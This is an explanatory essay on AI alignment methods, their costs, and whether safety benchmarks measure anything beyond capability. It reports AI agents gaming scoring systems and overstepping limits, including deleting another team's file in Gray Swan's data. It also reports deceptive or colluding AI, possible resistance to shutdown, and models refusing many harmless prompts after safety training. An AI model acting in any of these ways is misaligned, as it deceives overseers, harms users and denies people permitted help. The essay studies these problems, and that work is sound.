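The table lists fewer failure modes for the two costly methods, iterated amplification and Scientist AI, than the text does. In the text, Dung and Mai count a capability jump as a failure mode of Scientist AI, since an extremely capable chatbot might manipulate people or help someone misuse it even if it had no goals at first. They also write that the AI helpers in iterated amplification may deceive people or collude with one another, and they later name debate and Scientist AI as the only methods that avoid early deception.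 Going by the text, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and Scientist AI has two plus one unclear case.

### Low cost and shared failures

The three cheap methods, RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five failure modes and differ only on collusion, which RLHF avoids because its training signal comes directly from people. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the five shared failure modes, even according to the less favorable text.

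Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a shared training process. All three cheap methods start with a model that has already learned most of its abilities from text, then try to improve its behavior. If the model has learned to pretend by then, it may give whatever answers each kind of supervisor favors. All three also need a supervisor that can recognize a good answer. Human raters can't reward a model for telling the truth when nobody can check its claim, and researchers haven't shown that an AI evaluator works when it is much weaker than the model it evaluates.

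This suggests a more general reason to worry about low-overhead methods. They often have low overhead because they leave most of the existing system unchanged, so any problems in the unchanged parts remain.

A funder who insists on competitive methods doesn't have to accept all of RLHF's failure modes, because representation engineering is also competitive and has only two failure modes in the table, as few as iterated amplification. It doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge answers, because it looks for patterns inside the model, and Dung and Mai think it could probably suppress the patterns associated with emergent misalignment. They first describe it as a low-cost procedure but later call its tax moderate, which is hard to reconcile. Even a moderate tax would be much lower than Scientist AI's.

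### Why it matters whether failures are shared

Dung and Mai don't expect any single method to be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. They favor defense in depth, which means using several protections in the hope that at least one will work. Suppose a developer has ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability

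$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001,$$

or once in ten billion. If the layers always fail together, the developer is no safer with ten of them than with one, and the system still fails 10% of the time. A single method that failed 1% of the time would be better.

Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the chance of a condition that defeats every layer, and let $q$ be the chance that any one layer fails when that condition is absent. With $n$ layers that are otherwise independent, the chance of total failure is

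$$c + (1-c)\,q^n.$$

More layers shrink the second term but don't change the first. If $c$ is 1% and $q$ is 9%, ten layers fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as they would if they failed independently. An eleventh layer with the same weakness would barely reduce that risk, but one that fails half the time, independently of the shared condition, would cut it to about 0.5%. Adding a mediocre method with different weaknesses can therefore reduce the risk more than adding an excellent one that shares the existing layers' weaknesses.

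A common argument for concentrating on cheap methods depends on those methods not all failing together. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global problems, put the argument to Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer behind Scientist AI, in 2026. If patching current systems could lower the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, a perfect alternative could lower it by only 10 more percentage points. Bengio replied that society has the resources to try both. But if there is a 30% chance of a condition that defeats every patch and leads to disaster, patching can lower the risk by at most 20 points, and a design that works in that condition could lower it by another 30.

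The table gives a rough idea of what a competitiveness requirement would exclude. A developer that used all four cheap methods would still have no protection against early deception or bad generalization. Representation engineering alone has the same two gaps, so on these judgments adding the other three methods would close neither. Debate would protect against early deception, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining it with representation engineering. But Scientist AI is the only method in the table that also avoids bad generalization. If the requirement excludes Scientist AI, that gap stays open even if debate meets the requirement.

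This assumes that a developer can combine the methods, which nobody has shown for Scientist AI and ordinary training. It also assumes that the developer pays for every layer, because a cheap layer can make up for an expensive one's technical weaknesses without reducing its cost.

Dung and Mai see some value in methods that nobody uses yet. It isn't clear whether current training will produce AI systems that resist being shut down. If it does, a developer would benefit from already having a different training method that makes such resistance less likely.

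### Limits of the comparison

The table records Dung and Mai's own judgments, which they call highly exploratory and uncertain. They didn't measure how often any method fails. A "yes" might mean a 2% chance of failure or a 60% chance, so adding up the entries in a row wouldn't give a safety score.

The choice of methods also makes cheap methods look more alike. Three of the four come from the same family, so shared weaknesses are to be expected. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other measures for containing a model that is already misaligned. If they had included some of these, or several methods that examine a model's internal activity, the cheap group might have looked much more varied. The finding is better evidence about methods that share a training recipe than about cheap methods in general.

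Designs that exist only on paper also have an advantage because nobody has had much chance to see them fail. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by training real models. Dung and Mai treat Scientist AI as free of this problem because they see no particular reason to expect it in such a different system. That is a reasonable guess, but people also had no particular reason to expect emergent misalignment in language models before researchers found it there.

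The favorable ratings for representation engineering are uncertain too. Dung and Mai expect it to work at any level of capability because it detects the parts of a model that drive a behavior, but they also say it may fail if some dangerous behaviors don't correspond to stable patterns inside the model. The table has no column for this because it covers only general failure modes that many methods might share. That makes sense for studying whether methods fail together, but a method with few entries could still fail often. Representation engineering might also teach a model to deceive people more effectively, and the table doesn't distinguish methods that make deception worse from methods that merely fail to stop it.

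### Scientist AI in 2026

The entry for Scientist AI's tax needs updating, since its developers now say it could be competitive. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a much more precise account of how Scientist AI's central component would work.

This component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. It learns from much the same text as other models, but with labels that separate "somebody claimed this" from "this is true". Proofs and program outputs can be labeled as facts, but most of what people write is labeled only as a claim. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has to account for why they write it, which includes estimating how likely the Earth is to be flat. A user can then ask about the fact itself and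 get an answer that doesn't depend on what people would say or like to hear.

The training must also not depend on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make the world easier to forecast, for example by influencing people's decisions. The Predictor learns only to explain a fixed set of past data, so such influence brings it no reward. Separate code handles any actions. Before releasing an answer, this code uses the Predictor to estimate how much harm the answer might cause, and it withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

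Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous even behind its safety check. To be dangerous, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They assume that such patterns are rare among untrained networks and that training doesn't favor them. Like the arithmetic of independent layers, the argument relies on many errors having no common cause. It covers only goals that arise within the Predictor, and leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and hazards that the training data gives no reason to expect.

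In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he didn't expect Scientist AI to cost much more than an ordinary model. Developers could keep the same network designs and efficiency improvements and would change only the training objective and how the data is presented. He also expected a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model of the same size, because it would reason in a more structured way and learn about causes, which should help it handle unfamiliar situations.

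Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing in the idea if that was true. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that companies were competing so hard they considered only small changes to their current recipe. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that Scientist AI would perform well. They suggest that the alignment tax can include management attention, which a comparison of running costs would miss.

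The cost and the guarantees also depend on which version of Scientist AI a developer uses. To get the mathematical guarantees, a developer would have to train a new model from scratch. Using that model to monitor an equally capable agent would roughly double the computation, although Bengio thinks a specialized monitor could be smaller. Further training of an existing model would be much cheaper, but the guarantees would no longer apply. Customers would probably prefer an agent built on the Predictor, which could use it to identify actions that would achieve a goal safely. Bengio thinks similar mathematics will apply to such an agent, but the published proof doesn't cover one.

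LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as showing no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This means that the same honest training supports both, not that the Predictor would match a rival's agent at the jobs customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues are more careful, and say that competitive performance depends on further assumptions. They also specify what the labeling of claims and facts must achieve, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

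Bengio plans experiments that could settle some of this. He wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. LawZero will also continue training larger existing models to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. The results may be hard to interpret, because LawZero found that most openly available models do worse on benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind. Bengio suspects their developers fitted them too closely to the tests. If so, a drop in scores after Scientist AI training would look like an alignment tax even if the model had lost no real ability.

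According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' systems. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had promised up to C$300 million. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but that a full-scale model trained from scratch would take billions.

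Until those experiments are done, "unclear" seems a fairer entry for Scientist AI's tax than "yes". Bengio's current plan keeps much more of the standard recipe than many critics had assumed. But Dung and Mai were predicting how capable finished systems would be, and nobody has built one that could disprove their prediction.

LawZero is starting with the guardrail partly because companies are more likely to accept an addition to their systems than a replacement. This is some evidence against the claim that a competitiveness requirement eliminates slow designs, since LawZero has kept its slow design by changing the order of its work. But the change could also advance capabilities. If Bengio is right that the training makes AI more capable, another developer could copy it and leave out the guardrail, even though LawZero set out to avoid building agents.

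### Designs that rely on proof

Some researchers want stronger guarantees than Scientist AI offers. To prove that a system is safe, they need a mathematical model of its surroundings and a precise definition of harm. This is feasible for a controller that must keep the pressure in a tank below a fixed limit, but much harder for an assistant that must avoid manipulating people. Bengio thinks nobody can write a formula that identifies harm in situations involving people and society, and Scientist AI avoids the problem by estimating the probability of harms that people describe in ordinary language. Dung and Mai add that a valid proof may rely on too narrow a definition of safety, and that a provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use it.

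The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. According to an earlier description, the programme aimed to develop safety standards for transformational AI, and very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees. Programme director Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan from the start, in early 2024, was to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

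Its aim has since changed. ARIA now wants to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, because AI can write software much faster than people can check it. This has obvious practical value and doesn't require anyone to replace their AI with a provably safe one. ARIA's stated reason for the change isn't competitiveness, so the change doesn't prove that a competitiveness requirement pushed out a safer design. The new work might even make provably safe designs more competitive by reducing the labor that proofs require. That would help with the controller for the tank, but a general-purpose assistant would still need a definition of harm that nobody knows how to write.

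## What benchmark correlations show about safety and capability

Dung and Mai had to rely on judgment because nobody has built some of the designs they compared. For existing models, researchers can use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. But researchers who judge safety by benchmark scores can mistake capability gains for safety progress. Suppose a company trains a larger model with no new safety measures, and the model gets more answers right on a test of truthfulness. The company can report a higher safety score, even though it only made the model more capable.

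### Hendrycks and Mazeika's test

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed a test to guard against this. Researchers should measure how much a new safety method improves a safety metric and how much it changes general ability, using a stand-in for general ability such as image classification accuracy. The method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability. A more cautious version also requires that general ability hardly rise.

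Their main reason is that intelligence has mixed effects on safety. A more capable model may make fewer careless mistakes, but it can do more damage if someone misuses or loses control of it. So a method that raises both capability and a safety score may not reduce the total risk. They also think safety research should make models safer than they would have become anyway, and ordinary capability research already improves many safety scores. Pretraining image models on more data, for instance, makes them both more accurate and more robust.

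Anomaly detection, or noticing that an input is unlike anything the model saw in training, illustrates the test. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it. But some methods pass the test because they improve anomaly detection well beyond what a model's accuracy would predict, with little gain in accuracy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika were more suspicious of two popular safety goals. Training on people's preferences can amount to making models smarter, since people prefer smart models. Truthfulness combines honesty and well-calibrated confidence with accuracy, which capability researchers already work on.

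One objection is that some long-term safety problems can't be studied without more advanced AI. They reply that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied without it, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to develop the capabilities they need. This is reasonable as long as the safety problem doesn't have to be solved before those capabilities arrive.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's test is almost the opposite of a competitiveness requirement. In the earlier example of four safety methods, the requirement excluded the two that lowered a model's ability. The cautious version of the test would exclude the one that raised it, so a funder who applied both would have one method left. Hendrycks and Mazeika still want researchers to reduce the capability lost to safety features, so that future decision-makers will include more of these features.

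### How Ren and colleagues measured the overlap

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. The term means presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The study covered 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants.

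They began by testing every model on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that each benchmark had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weights that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. Each model's total is its general capabilities score:

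$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j^2 = 1.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight. If all the weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78% in the base models'. It is therefore a decent summary, although it will partly miss a model's unusual strength in one subject.

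Finally, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on the capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

Five invented models illustrate this. The misconceptions test measures how often a model avoids repeating popular errors, and jailbreak resistance is how often it withstands prompts meant to bypass its safeguards.

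| Model | Capabilities score | Misconceptions test | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 30% | 60% |
| B | −2 | 42% | 35% |
| C | 0 | 40% | 80% |
| D | 1 | 55% | 40% |
| E | 5 | 70% | 65% |

With $n$ models and no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the misconceptions test, only B and C trade places. Their ranks each differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. On jailbreak resistance, the order from worst to best is B, D, A, E, C. The squared differences add up to 14, and the correlation is $1 - 84/120 = 0.3$.

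Ren and colleagues would write these as 90% and 30%, and they count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between the ability benchmarks was 67.5%. The math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

### High and low correlations

Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to have high correlations with ability. The main results for language models cover about 20 measures, and ten of them are above 40%. These examples are for chat models:

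| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
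| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe by that measure. The WMDP result is unsurprising, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology. Greater capability can raise some safety scores while making misuse easier.

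Two benchmarks that sound alike can measure quite different things. BBQ, a test of social bias, has an ambiguous version, whose questions don't contain enough information to answer, and a disambiguated version, whose questions do. The disambiguated version is largely a reading test, and its correlation with ability is 76.8%, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous version. The BBQ paper presented the disambiguated version as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models. This is the most concrete case of safetywashing that Ren and colleagues describe.

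A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend as much on the scoring formula as on the questions. Calibration is one example. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always gives 100%. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.10 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model scores better because it is more accurate. Root mean square calibration error, which leaves accuracy out, is 0 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. Across the chat models, good Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for good scores on root mean square calibration error.

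The correlation coefficients are imprecise. With 26 independent chat models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70%. The actual uncertainty is greater because eight of the models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family and so aren't independent. The difference between 33% and 46% could therefore be noise, but the difference between TruthfulQA and Sycophancy is far too large to be.

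Rank correlations also ignore how much the scores differ. If the five invented models had scored between 50.1% and 50.5% on the misconceptions test, in the same order, the correlation would still have been 0.9. Ren and colleagues refer to a benchmark's "slope" to deal with this, but one reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the paper's methods section never defines the term.

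### What a correlation can't show about a method

A correlation across models doesn't show what a particular safety method does. Suppose a new method raises all five invented models' scores on the misconceptions test by 10 points and leaves their abilities unchanged. This is the kind of method Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted, but because every model gains the same amount, the correlation stays at 0.9. Now suppose another method raises every model's jailbreak resistance by 10 points and its capabilities score by 1. This method has a capability spillover, but the correlation stays at 0.3.

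Newer models tend to be more capable, and they have often had more safety training too. Safety scores could therefore rise with capability even if capability did nothing to raise them.

Extra safety training in the most capable chat models can't fully explain the correlations between ability and scores on TruthfulQA and ETHICS, because base models, which have had no assistant training, still show correlations of 69.7% and 70.3%. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks has a correlation with ability of −79.2% among base models, but only −31.4% among chat models. A plausible explanation is that more capable base models write more competent answers to harmful requests, and that later training partly prevents this.

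Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model constant when evaluating safety methods would last. Early research on how well image classifiers handle blur and other corruption used metrics that controlled for general ability, but later work drifted toward metrics that didn't. Once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers face strong pressure to raise the score by whatever means work, including using a bigger model. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark, as the better calibration measure does.

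Benchmark correlations are a good way to decide which benchmarks a field should adopt, but they don't show whether a given method made a model safer, more capable or both. Showing that takes experiments that change one method at a time. Judging benchmarks by these correlations is also a bit unfair to datasets such as QuALITY. Researchers who study how people can supervise AI use QuALITY to compare supervision methods, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much that better models get more answers right.

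Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow. If truthfulness improves with scale, capability researchers will improve it without help. But they might not do so in time, and a property that improves with scale may still fall short of what a dangerous application needs. *The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post, recommends that solutions to AI safety should get better with more computation. One of its examples is a debate between AIs that gives people more confidence in the result the longer it runs. Although the two recommendations are nearly opposite, a researcher can follow both by looking for a problem that bigger models don't solve by themselves, and then for a solution that makes good use of more computation.

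### Later studies

Research since 2024 has made "safety" look less like a single quantity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those labeled with the same ability usually rank models similarly. Benchmarks labeled as tests of refusal or bias often don't, and some pairs are negatively correlated. The study doesn't attribute this to bad construction, because a concept like bias may have several parts that aren't correlated.

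*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data to check whether benchmarks with low capability correlations agree with one another. The three jailbreak tests agreed, but many other pairs had very low correlations. So benchmarks that don't measure capability don't necessarily all measure a single property called safety, and a developer could choose whichever one its model does well on.

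Safety has also correlated weakly with capability in tests of AI agents. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and users' ratings of them.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much these correlations can depend on the choice of models. Among 21 models, the correlation between capability and misalignment was −0.45. It weakened to −0.16 when 19 newer models were added, and in one group of six new models it was +0.54. Even the larger sample was too small to rule out a correlation of −0.45.

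The same study compares models from the same organization, which partly controls for differences in how companies train. The correlations between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 on misalignment tests and +0.26 on jailbreak tests. There are too few models per organization to rule out a modest relationship, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the safety tests mostly measure capability.

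### Whether cheating follows capability

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it fools the scoring system instead of doing the job, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for most of the range:

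| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating seems to fall as models become more capable, but newer models may also have had more training against cheating, and the earlier correlations have the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differ more than twofold within the Gemini 4 family. All these rates are rough estimates, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

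Models that do well on one of Gray Swan's tests don't always do well on the others, so ability alone doesn't determine how safe a model is. Google's newest models do worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating, but they are among the best at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The companies have probably put their effort into different problems.

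AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* addresses the question more directly, using an automated monitor to look for cheating in tests of hacking ability. Every model sometimes attempted to cheat, with no clear trend by capability. AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating. Gray Swan's results fit that inference, although neither organization tested it by varying the training.

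Customers also have good reason to dislike cheating, because an agent that fakes its results hasn't done the work. A company could reduce cheating purely to sell a better product. In that case the alignment tax would be negative, and low cheating rates would be weak evidence of how the company handles safety problems its customers don't notice.

### Benchmarks and research incentives

If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general ability, a company can improve its safety record just by making its models more capable, which it would do anyway. Ren and colleagues suggest several ways this could distort research. Companies may want good publicity, grant applicants may describe capability work as safety work, and people may assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety. These are plausible, but the study compares benchmark scores and doesn't count grants or papers. Apart from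 individual cases like BBQ, it shows that researchers could pass off capability gains as safety progress, but not how often they do.

These correlations also do not isolate the effect of requiring alignment methods to be competitive. TruthfulQA scores would rise with model ability even if no funder had ever asked whether a safety method was competitive.

The correlations suggest that the requirement is most likely to steer research toward capability gains when the safety benchmark tracks general ability. Suppose a funder ranks safety methods by their TruthfulQA scores and rejects any that lower general ability. A method that simply makes models smarter will pass the cutoff and probably rank near the top. If the funder ranks methods by jailbreak resistance instead, making models smarter won't help much, so the same requirement could have little effect on capability work.

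A competitiveness requirement could make spillovers easier to detect. A funder enforcing it would have to measure each model's general ability before and after applying the safety method, and Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to report those measurements. Chen and colleagues already took such measurements to catch methods that made models worse. Publishing the gains as well as the losses would take almost no extra work.

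## Experiments on what safety training costs or adds

To find out what a safety method does to a particular model, researchers can test the model, apply the method and test it again. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the measured alignment tax as the difference between the two results:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}}).$$

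Here $\theta$ is the model's weights before or after safety training, and $\Phi$ is the model's score on a set of general ability tests. The result is positive if safety training lowered the score and negative if it raised it. The formula covers only what Leike calls the performance tax, so money and delay have to be counted separately.

The size of the alignment tax alone doesn't determine whether an experiment supports the steering argument. If a method removes the tax but leaves the model no more capable than before, the experiment doesn't support the argument. If a method makes a model safer by making it more capable, the support depends on whether that capability would have been developed anyway. Critics predict a clear rise in capability with little improvement in safety.

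### A large tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the tax on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They trained separate copies on two sets of 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. Each DirectRefusal answer is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while each SafeChain answer begins with lengthy reasoning. They then tested each model on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new harmful requests.

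| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

The tax is 7.09 points for SafeChain (63.40 − 56.31) and 30.91 points for DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, so there was almost no development tax despite the very large performance tax.

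In these results, the measured tax also depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with the original Qwen model, the SafeChain model scores 15.55 points higher on reasoning, which someone could report as a large negative tax, but it gives harmful answers nearly twice as often.

SafeChain's smaller tax of 7.09 points is less certain because almost half of it comes from three questions on AIME24. That test has only 30 questions, so the SafeChain model's 10-point drop on it amounts to three questions. The DirectRefusal tax is far too large to be explained by a few questions.

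Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, using only the science test. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of one, from DeepSeek, by 1 point and the score of the other, LIMO32B, by 8 points. LIMO32B's harmful answers also rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The researchers suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so their style was similar to its own.

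### How much of the tax comes from the training examples

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the same model. Before safety training, they asked the model to rewrite the reasoning and answers in its own words. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead.

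The model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training. Its average fell to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones. Rewriting the examples therefore reduced the loss from 39.3 points to 9.1. It also lowered the average on three tests of refusing harmful requests, but only from 99.5% to 96.3%. Rewriting helped less with STAR-1, a more carefully reasoned set of examples, raising the reasoning average from 40.7% to 44.1%.

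So most of the DirectRefusal tax came from training the model on text unlike its own, not from teaching it to refuse. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. They take this as a sign that the model could already recognize harmful requests and needed only a few examples to start acting on that knowledge.

This is a small but fairly clean example of what a strict competitiveness requirement can miss. The pass mark that Chen and colleagues used would have rejected DirectRefusal, which left the fewest harmful answers of any method Huang and colleagues tried. Further research removed about three quarters of its tax, using simple ideas about data rather than a new design. The remaining 9 points are a lot, so it would probably still fail. The experiment shows that a first measurement of a method's tax can be a poor guide to how much of that tax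 is unavoidable, though it doesn't show that Scientist AI's tax would shrink as easily.

### Protecting general ability during training

A more general approach changes the training itself. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Each step follows a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to improve performance on the current task. A step that improves safety may also disturb weights that other abilities depend on.

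Sun, Zhang and colleagues reduce this interference by projection. They compute gradients on small samples of general tasks, such as answering truthfully, and remove the part of each safety gradient $g$ that lies along those directions:

$$\tilde g = g - U U^{\top} g.$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that together cover the general-task gradients. In a model with only two weights, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and general ability depends on the direction (1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 4). A small step then leaves the first weight unchanged and improves safety at 16/25, or 64%, of the original rate.

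The method was tested on two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Llama3.1-8B averaged 49.3 on the six general tests before safety training and 43.1 after two ordinary rounds of it, a drop of about 6.3 points. With projection, it averaged 47.9, a drop of 1.4. Its average on the four safety tests rose from 63 to about 80 with or without projection, although it did noticeably worse with projection on one of them.

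Projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes in one comparison. It also protects only the abilities that researchers include examples of. When they used examples of helpfulness alone, a Qwen model scored 1.94% on a test of factual recall, compared with 3.33% before safety training. Examples of truthfulness brought the score back to 3.17%.

Here the tax fell and the model gained almost no general ability, so the result does not directly support the steering argument. Another developer could use projection to teach a model new skills without erasing old ones, which would be a capability spillover. But capability researchers already had the technique, because Sun, Zhang and colleagues adapted it from continual learning, an established field that studies that problem.

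### A near-zero tax and what it leaves out

The largest recent experiment, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a milder form of projection that removes part of a safety gradient only when the gradient would make reasoning worse. It trains a model on safety, mathematics and coding together, and rewards the model for working out whether a request is harmful before answering.

The tested models had between 1.5 billion and 671 billion weights. On five general tests, the average tax was −1.5 points for the smallest model, 0.7 for a 7-billion-weight model and −0.5 for a 14-billion-weight one. The only tax reported for the largest model comes from a test of general knowledge, where its score fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. Safety improved a great deal, with the 7-billion-weight model's average safety score rising from 44% to 93%.

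The training that produced the two negative taxes also included mathematics and coding problems, so the results don't show that learning to be safe made the models smarter. Leaving those problems out lowered the 7-billion-weight model's mathematics and coding scores. Some individual scores also fell, which the average doesn't show. Even with the full method, the same model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

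Safety training also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts, a more serious drawback that doesn't appear in the general tests. On a set of harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests brought it down to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. The safety scores that Sun, Liu and colleagues publish for the 7-billion-weight model with the near-zero tax match those of the version that refused 47.7%. Ordinary users would meet fewer unnecessary refusals than in this test, since most of their requests don't look dangerous, but they would hardly consider this model free of drawbacks.

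*Who Pays More for Safety* calls lost usefulness of this kind a "safety cost" because other researchers had used "safety tax" for lost reasoning ability alone. A competitiveness requirement that covers only mathematics and coding could therefore defeat its own purpose by allowing a method that customers would reject.

### Training on text about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* recommends its method partly because it is easy to adopt, so the paper's results can show what kind of research the competitiveness requirement encourages.

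The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They trained one on ordinary web text, another on similar text after filtering out most discussion of AI, and a third on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the third model's training data.

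The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model with the extra documents 9%. The documents covered similar scenarios, but the effect was just as strong on separate questions they didn't cover, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The effect also persisted after the usual later training to act as an assistant. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were then 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one with the extra documents.

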